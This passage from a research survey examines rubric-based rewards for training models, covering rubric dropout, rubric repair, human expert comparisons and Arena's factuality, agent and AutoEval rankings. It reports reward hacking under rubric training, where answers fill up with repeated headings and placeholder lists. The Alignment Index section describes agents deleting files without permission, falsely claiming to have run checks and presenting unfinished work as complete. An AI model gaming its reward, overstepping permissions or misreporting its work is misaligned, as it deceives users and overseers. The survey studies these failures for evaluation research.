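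On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which answers the training favours. It adds noise, and it adds most to answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion. Suppose that one answer leads its group by 10 points because of one heavy criterion, and another leads by 10 because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 5 points on average. The first lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The second has a standard deviation of

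√(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6

An answer that is better in many ways therefore gets a steadier reward than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the models' answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The medical prompts came from the hard part of HealthBench and the science prompts came from ResearchQA. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

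| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

With the full rubric in medicine, Claude's score for the answers peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training verifier's score for them climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell much more steeply. By the end, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length.

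With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric. The best scores were close either way, so the method mainly helps developers who train for too long, and those who can tell when to stop training would gain little. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained at each step.

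The medical gains could also be due to chance. The largest gain Yang and colleagues report is 3 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 23.2% to 26.2%. This is the only setting they ran twice, and the other run scored 23.1%, no better than the full rubric. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the difference between those two runs, but it comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter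 medical model, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

### Repairing the list

Dropout doesn't change the rubric, so the model still isn't penalized for errors that no criterion mentions. Other researchers try to find the missing criteria before or during training.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing exploitable flaws in a rubric before training begins. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no change.

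The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which refines a rubric by comparing strong answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing an actual faulty answer.

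In training, RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three small models. Its lead over the next-best method was often small, at 0.3 to 1.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The researchers fairly call these results indirect evidence against reward hacking. They didn't follow the models through a long training run to see whether scores from a stronger judge would eventually fall.

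Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, add criteria during training. At each step, their method pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, and o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new criteria, about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. In one example, the question is about testing for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Answers get full marks whether they add an irrelevant detail about solubility or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing answers can reveal both kinds of addition.

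The mathematical argument for this method is that a reward with missing criteria pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction, with an error at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. Adding a valid missing criterion therefore lowers the upper limit on the error, though the actual error may be far below that limit.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria.

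| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | With answer length controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Ordinary rubric training appears to raise the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappears when the comparison controls for length. This result, from rubrics written by people, supports what Mahmoud and colleagues found with machine-written ones. The added criteria brought a small but real improvement of about 2 points. Scores on held-out human-written criteria also rose, from 61.0% to 63.2% for general requests and from 39.2% to 41.5% for expert ones. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking directly, though some of the added criteria target it, such as one against listing too many things.

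*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a model that searches the web and writes research answers. Its instructions require the model to support every non-trivial claim with a retrieved passage and mark the exact words that the passage supports. A verifier can then check each claim against its source, as Farrow and colleagues did to catch errors that rubrics had missed.

### What human experts thought of the trained model

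The best evidence that rubric training can please people comes from a Meta project, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025), which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. A language model extracted goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of Qwen from before this training graded the plans. The grader was given the rubric, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

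Then 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per judgement.

| Question | Experts choosing the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
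| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. As Mahmoud and colleagues also found, the trained model covered more but was less concise. But these judges were people, and they thought the added coverage was worth the loss of concision.

Goel and colleagues had taken several precautions that may explain the better outcome. Plans grew much longer in early trials, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words. The verifier also checked each part of a plan against seven general guidelines, including that it should have no overlooked flaws and waste no effort. In a test with a smaller model, removing these guidelines cut the share of criteria met from 29.7% to 19.8%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude graded with the same guidelines, though, so the comparison favours the model trained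 on them.

The verifier's score kept rising throughout training, but after about step 120 Claude's score no longer kept pace, and later plans contained more unnecessary detail. The experts judged plans from the model at step 100, before these problems appeared, so their verdict doesn't cover later versions.

The verifier scored the plans as wasting less and less effort, while Claude scored them as wasting more, and the experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude was right. But language models are an uncertain substitute for experts on such questions. A panel of three leading models agreed only modestly with the experts' majority choice (kappa 0.30). If agreement is similarly low for medical answers, the rubric-free judges' 78.4% preference for the untrained model is a weak guide to what physicians would choose.

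### Whether the ceiling is higher than for reward models

Rubric rewards produce much the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. Yang and Guo's team and Goel and colleagues both make this comparison. The pattern held for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with a full collapse in science and a mild decline in medicine.

A better verifier does let a model reach a higher score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the best HealthBench score was 7.8 points above the starting point with the weak verifier and 10.5 points above with the strong one, and the score in the strong-verifier run barely declined after its peak. But the same is true of reward models, since Gao and colleagues got better results from proxies trained on more data.

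None of these studies trained models against both a rubric and a strong preference-based reward model until both rewards failed, with the same independent judge scoring the results. Their curves also can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured how far the model had moved from its starting point. These studies count training steps, and a step can move one model much further than another. The claim that rubrics have a higher ceiling than preferences is therefore untested, and the curves so far appear to show the same overoptimization problem with rubrics.

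Rubrics make the fault easier for a developer to find. When a reward model overrates long answers, the error lies somewhere in billions of parameters. With a rubric, anyone can count how much weight rewards inclusion and how much penalises mistakes, then add a criterion for brevity. The developer must still decide how many points brevity is worth compared with one more correct fact, and ratings from judges working without a rubric suggest that the RubricHub criteria give brevity far too little weight.

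## Do these methods keep human preference or replace it with checks?

Most rubrics mix things a program can test, such as whether code runs, with questions no program can settle, such as how many points brevity is worth. How far they replace human preference therefore depends on what the criteria measure and who chose them.

### Three kinds of criteria

Some criteria can be checked without anyone's opinion, such as whether code passes its test suite or a picture contains three apples. Others are professional standards. For example, pharmacists decided that an answer about warfarin should send the user to a pharmacist, for reasons they can explain and mostly agree on. The rest are matters of taste, such as whether a picture is beautiful, and two informed people can disagree about them without either being wrong.

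In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with rubrics that contain all three. They list six aspects that a rubric may cover. The table sorts these for an imaginary prompt, a watercolour of three red apples to the left of a sign reading OPEN.

| Aspect | Kind | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | Fact | Whether a half-hidden apple counts |
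| Text in the image | Fact | Whether a smudged N spoils the sign |
| Position of objects | Fact | Whether an apple in front of the sign is also to its left |
| Attributes such as colour | Mostly fact | Where red ends and orange begins |
| Consistent style | Professional standard | What an illustrator would accept as watercolour |
| Aesthetics | Taste | Nearly everything |

Preference enters this rubric in three places, even though four of the six aspects are mostly factual. First, the language model o4-mini chooses the criteria. It writes ten at a time over several rounds, then picks the ten most relevant to the prompt. Second, the number of criteria about an aspect determines its weight, because the reward is the share of the ten criteria met. If six criteria concern the apples and one concerns beauty, beauty makes up 10% of the reward. Third, o4-mini must judge borderline cases, because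 it has to answer yes or no to whether the image fully meets each criterion.

Training on these rubrics raised the score of an image generator built on a 3.8-billion-parameter language model from 76.2% to 84.7% on GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Training with HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, raised it only to 80.4%. Because GenEval tests only factual criteria, this is good evidence that rubrics help generators meet such criteria, but it doesn't show whether they make images more beautiful.

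Facts and standards are harder to separate in medicine and law. A verifier can confirm that an answer mentions bleeding, but whether it should mention bleeding is a professional judgement. A rubric made up entirely of yes-or-no checks can therefore still rest on opinion, and physicians often disagreed about the checks in HealthBench too.

### Arena's factuality leaderboard

Arena built its ranking on votes alone for three years. In July 2026, it added an optional version of its text and search leaderboards that also counts whether answers are true. This version checks for errors directly, whereas style control only discounts the length and formatting that might hide them.

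Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into individual claims. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and can be checked on the web, such as the age of the US president, and leaves out opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts the estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. It has labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles.

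Each battle then gets a factual result. If p(A) and p(B) are the average truth probabilities of the two answers' claims, the result for A is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p(A) − p(B))/T))

The constant T sets how much a given gap between two answers' average scores counts toward a win. Arena chose T so that the factual results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 95% would get 0.73 of a win against one averaging 85%.

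An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. If neither answer contains a checkable claim, which happens in about 24% of text battles, only the vote counts.

Arena then fits one score per model to both kinds of result, using what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model. The fit looks for the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting factual results)

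plus a small penalty that keeps scores from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking is the ordinary one, and at 100% votes no longer matter.

With only two models, the fitted win rate is the weighted average of the two results, if each error is averaged over its own battles and the small penalty is ignored. For example, if model A wins 52% of the votes but averages 0.40 on factual results, its fitted win rate is a weighted average of 0.52 and 0.40.

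| Factuality weight | Fitted win rate for A | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | +14 |
| 10% | 50.8% | +6 |
| 25% | 49.0% | −7 |
| 50% | 46.0% | −28 |
| 100% | 40.0% | −70 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 17%. When models are this close, a weight of 25% lets a one-point lead in the votes offset a three-point deficit in factuality. Arena expects this weight to keep unfactual models out of first place, which is plausible mainly because the leading models are so close in the votes. The 7-point lead at the top of the text leaderboard in November 2026 would disappear if the runner-up were 21 points ahead on factuality. A model with a 100-point lead in the votes could be much less factual than its rivals and still come first.

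Most of the models people like best lose points as the weight rises. GPT and Grok models gain or stay level, Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 falls sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, which were far apart only on expert prompts, also differ in factuality. Opus 4.5 was the most factual Opus model until version 4.8, while the Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than Grok 4 before it. Two models are weak evidence, but we would expect this difference if votes on expert prompts partly reflect correctness.

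The leaderboard is the clearest case of checks replacing voters, but it still depends on several choices that checks can't settle. Averaging gives every claim equal weight, so an answer with nine true statements and one recommending a lethal dose of paracetamol would score about 90%. It also measures the proportion of false claims instead of their number, so tripling an answer's length at the same error rate doesn't lower its Arena score, although it did lower scores from the judges Mahmoud and colleagues used.

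The weight of 25% is another such choice. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes that the company's fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. It argues that people would prefer a long, helpful answer that is 90% true to a short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high. Although which answer contains more errors is a matter of fact, Arena chooses how much those errors count, and users can't change the weight.

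### Agent Arena and the Alignment Index

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that do whole jobs with tools such as web search and a command line, and it drops the comparison between two answers. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and records what happens, initially using five signals.

| Signal | What counts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | User |
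| Praise or complaint | More praise than complaint in the user's messages | User |
| Steerability | The user corrects the model and accepts the repair | User |
| Bash recovery | How quickly the model gets past an error on the command line | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The model calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Because Arena assigns models at random, a difference in results comes from the model and not from easier jobs. Arena takes a model's average result and subtracts the average expected if every model were equally likely to get the session. If users approve 62% of a model's tasks and the expected rate is 55%, the model's gain on that signal is 7 points. The model's "net improvement" is its average gain across all signals. Arena (2026) put this at 12.19% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.86% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

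Agent Arena replaces the vote but still relies largely on user preference, since three of its five signals record a user's reaction. That reaction may be better informed than a vote, because the user has seen the finished work and may have tried it. But a user can still approve a spreadsheet with a wrong formula.

The automated signals also needed human judgement. In October, Arena stopped using simple rules to detect command-line failures because they had flagged correct tests and empty searches as errors. A language model now decides whether the agent was at fault. The old command-line score measured only recovery, so a model that never made an error got no credit. Steerability had the same flaw until a revision in September, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Many models changed rank after the command-line revision, although the models themselves had not changed.

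Checks and human reactions can be hard to tell apart once a site has combined them, as Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) does. The index draws on task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and command-line reliability. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than the next model. On task completion alone, it scored 1,338 and came second to Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the index is any kind of average of the four signals, Fable must have scored above 1,487 on at least one of the others. That signal could be praise, which is a preference, or reliability, which mostly isn't.

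The Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October, measures failures that users may never notice. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions, counting unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. These failures include deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. A user who believes such a claim will probably approve the work, so neither a vote nor an approval button would reveal the problem. Arena had already seen agents present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

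A log can show that a model deleted a file or skipped a test, but whether the deletion was unauthorised depends on what the user wanted, which the user may not have stated. Arena says the index measures how well models "act in line with human intent". The index therefore replaces the user's verdict on the result, but still depends on the user's wishes.

### AutoEval: votes without voters

AutoEval, launched in July 2026, gives new models a score before people have voted on them. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and uses it as follows:

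1. Arena samples real prompts from live battles, with the answers that other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena adds these artificial votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the scores as usual.

The first score takes less than an hour and carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted. To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it on models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the live-vote ranking at more than 0.98. For pairs of models, AutoEval chose the right winner more than 90% of the time when the real gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

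A high correlation is easier to reach when some models are much better than others, but many adjacent models at the top of the text leaderboard are less than 10 points apart. AutoEval can therefore place a new model near the top but can't reliably distinguish first place from third.

AutoEval replaces voters with a model of their votes, so it reproduces their preferences, including the mistaken ones. If visitors tend to choose confident answers with false claims about cake pans, an accurate model will choose them too. Arena also has to keep retraining it, because expectations change and the differences between good models become subtler.

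### Criteria learned from people's choices

Some rubrics derive every criterion from human preferences. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 256 pairs of images for which a person has already chosen the better one. Gemini 3 Flash explains each choice and turns the explanation into criteria that could apply to other images. A second model, the judge, then estimates the probability that each image meets each criterion. Two of the four researchers also work at Arena.

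A regression then finds the weights that best predict the human choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wⱼ(sⱼ(A) − sⱼ(B))))

Here sⱼ is an image's score on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. A penalty pushes the weights of useless and duplicate criteria to zero, and the method deletes those criteria. Gemini then proposes new criteria based on the pairs that the remaining ones still get wrong.

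This is the reward-model formula from ordinary preference training, with the reward equal to the weighted sum of the criteria, so the rubric is a reward model that people can read. Kao and colleagues depart from pure prediction only by requiring positive weights. A negative weight would make an image lose points for meeting a stated merit, and excluding such weights slightly improved the predictions.

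*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea without the regression. A model writes criteria for each labelled example, and the method keeps them only if a judge applying them makes the same choice as the person did. Otherwise, the model revises them. The method then groups the criteria it kept into themes for use on new images.

Both teams tested their rubrics on choices they had not used when writing them. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 pairs with experts' choices for each of four tasks. The table shows how often each judge matched the experts on text-to-image generation.

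| Rubric method | Judge | Judge alone | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric-T2I | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% | 62.7% |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | GPT-5 | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% | 78.9% |

For AutoRubric-T2I, the last column gives the better of two rubrics learned from different datasets. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gain with Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance. The gains from Auto-Rubric as Reward are more convincing because the method also improved all three judges on three other sets of choices, by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

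HPSv3, a newer reward model trained on people's choices, scored about 60% on the same expert pairs. Even the smallest judge did slightly better than that when given a short rubric. But the choice of judge matters far more than the rubric, which adds only about 4 or 5 points, while replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 3.1 Pro adds 17.5 without any rubric. Most of the information these systems hold about people's preferences is therefore inside the judge, where nobody can inspect it.

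Written criteria also match human choices less often than a model trained on many votes from the same source. On held-out pairs from its own dataset, HPSv3 matched 74.0% of the choices, while the rubric that Kao and colleagues learned from 256 of that dataset's pairs matched 63.9% with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 70.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. Similarly, Arena reports that its image reward model for AutoEval, trained on more than 3 million pairs, beat the next-best reward model of its type by more than 9 points on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. If that rival scored about 60%, as HPSv3 did there, Arena's model reached about 69%, more than either rubric achieved with the 8-billion-parameter judge.

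Learned rubrics still worked better than HPSv3 as training rewards. Kao and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the small judge and tested it on TIIF, an instruction-following benchmark. On short prompts, the rubric raised the score from 65.3% to 71.6%, and HPSv3 raised it to 68.8%. On short prompts in UniGenBench++, a similar benchmark, the rubric raised the score from 61.0% to 62.7%, while HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8%.

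Training on the reward model HPSv3 can lead an image generator to add things the prompt didn't include. In one example, the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. People often like pictures of people, so HPSv3 had learned a real preference and applied it where it didn't belong.

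Kao and colleagues also showed 30 people four images for each of 20 prompts, one from the untrained model and one from each of three trained versions, and asked them to choose the best. The participants chose the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The stated margin of error is about 4 points, but the true margin is probably wider because the 600 choices cover only 20 prompts.

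### Arena's training with votes and rubrics

In October 2026, Arena trained two existing image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, by combining a reward based on 5 million votes with explicit rubric rewards. The trained FLUX.2-dev reached second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard, and the trained Ideogram 4 overtook every publicly listed open-source model.

The FLUX result is more impressive because on 3 June, Arena (2026) listed no model from FLUX's developer, Black Forest Labs, in the top twelve. Ideogram's open model was already ninth, ahead of every other open model, so it may have needed only a small improvement.

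Live voting is a strong test of whether people like the images, since visitors choose without a rubric. It is weaker evidence that the method is useful in general, because the training and test votes came from the same site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had found that text models gain a similar advantage from training on data from the site that ranks them. Arena owns both the data and the leaderboard.

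Second place alone doesn't show what the rubrics contributed. Votes alone might have achieved the same result, or the rubrics might have kept the vote-based reward from failing as HPSv3 did with the chef's hat. Distinguishing these possibilities requires training the same starting model by the same amount, once with only votes and once with only rubrics. Combining the rewards also requires a weight for each, and Feng and colleagues warn that such weights need careful tuning and can make training unstable. Like the 25% on the factuality leaderboard, these weights determine how much accuracy counts relative to appeal.

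### What a list loses when votes go

People often learn what they want by seeing something they don't want. Arena found that users of its agents usually start by delegating a whole job, but after the first response they take back control far more often than they delegate more. Someone who asks for a cover letter may not realize they dislike jokes in it until they read a draft that has one. Their vote can reflect that dislike without an explanation, but a rubric written from the request alone has no criterion for it. Methods that learn from people's choices can add one later.

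Users also differ in what they prefer. Suppose half of them prefer bright pictures and half prefer muted ones. In a rubric fitted to everyone's choices, brightness doesn't predict which picture people choose, so its weight falls to zero and it drops out. The remaining criteria reflect only what most people share. A Bradley-Terry score also averages over users, but researchers can still regroup the votes behind it, as Gu and colleagues did to compare software engineers with other voters. That is no longer possible once a developer has reduced the votes to a single list of criteria.

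Rubrics work least well for creative writing, because its merits are the hardest to list in advance. Under Ant Group's rubric for a plain narrative style, a moving story in long sentences would lose points. A developer can write another rubric for that kind of story, but an original writer may succeed in a way that neither rubric covers. Fact-checking doesn't measure these merits either. Arena skips statements such as a fictional boy's age and home town, and a battle between two stories with no checkable claims has no effect on the factual part of the score, so even Arena's factuality leaderboard relies entirely on votes for such prompts.

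### What votes never measured

Defenders of checks can answer that votes were always a poor measure of correctness, so replacing them for that purpose loses little. Arena's own data support this, showing a positive but weak correlation between a model's vote score and its factuality score. Vote scores have risen for nearly every company, yet Arena found steady improvement in factuality only at OpenAI. Google's most factual models are still the Gemini 2.5 series, although visitors have long preferred its newer models.

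Voters have many errors to catch. On the text leaderboard, about 87% of claims were true and answers contained five claims on average, so there were about two false claims in every three answers. On the search leaderboard, 89% were true and answers contained nearly ten claims, so there was about one false claim per answer. The sample includes weak models, and a pedantic checker will reject some claims that most readers would accept. Even so, these error rates suggest much more room for improvement than the votes do, since users reject both answers in 9% of battles between two top models.

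This reply is strong for facts and weaker for professional standards, where experts must write the checks. It doesn't apply to taste, because there is no correct answer that voters could have missed. Arena roughly follows this division. It added fact-checking to its text and search leaderboards but still ranks image models by votes.

### How to tell replacement from restatement

To test whether a rubric keeps human preference, researchers can ask people who haven't seen it whether they prefer the model trained on it. They should if the rubric matches their preferences. If it uses a different standard instead, they may have no preference or even prefer the model without that training, although its answers are worse by that standard.

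People may also like an answer because it is more accurate, so preference alone can't settle the question. The test needs a second, independent measurement, such as an error count by a specialist who doesn't use the rubric.

| | Fewer errors | No fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the trained model | The rubric serves both standards | The rubric restates preference |
| People don't prefer it | The rubric replaces preference with correctness | Training has raised the score and little else |

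The image experiment by Kao and colleagues comes closest to the top left cell. People chose the rubric-trained model's images most often, and the model also followed instructions better on two benchmarks. But the rubric's criteria came from human choices, so the model's images would be popular even if the rubric only restated those preferences.

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained belongs in the bottom row, if the language models that judged it without the rubric are a fair substitute for human judges. Its answers also contained more false claims, which suggests it belongs in the right-hand cell.

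A more decisive experiment would use a rubric that experts wrote without seeing any votes. Researchers would train one copy of a strong model on that rubric and another on votes, keeping answer length equal. Ordinary users would then choose between the two copies' answers, while specialists counted the errors in both. If users preferred the copy trained on votes and specialists found fewer errors in the other, the rubric would have replaced preference. If users liked the rubric-trained copy at least as well, the rubric would have captured much of what users wanted without consulting them.
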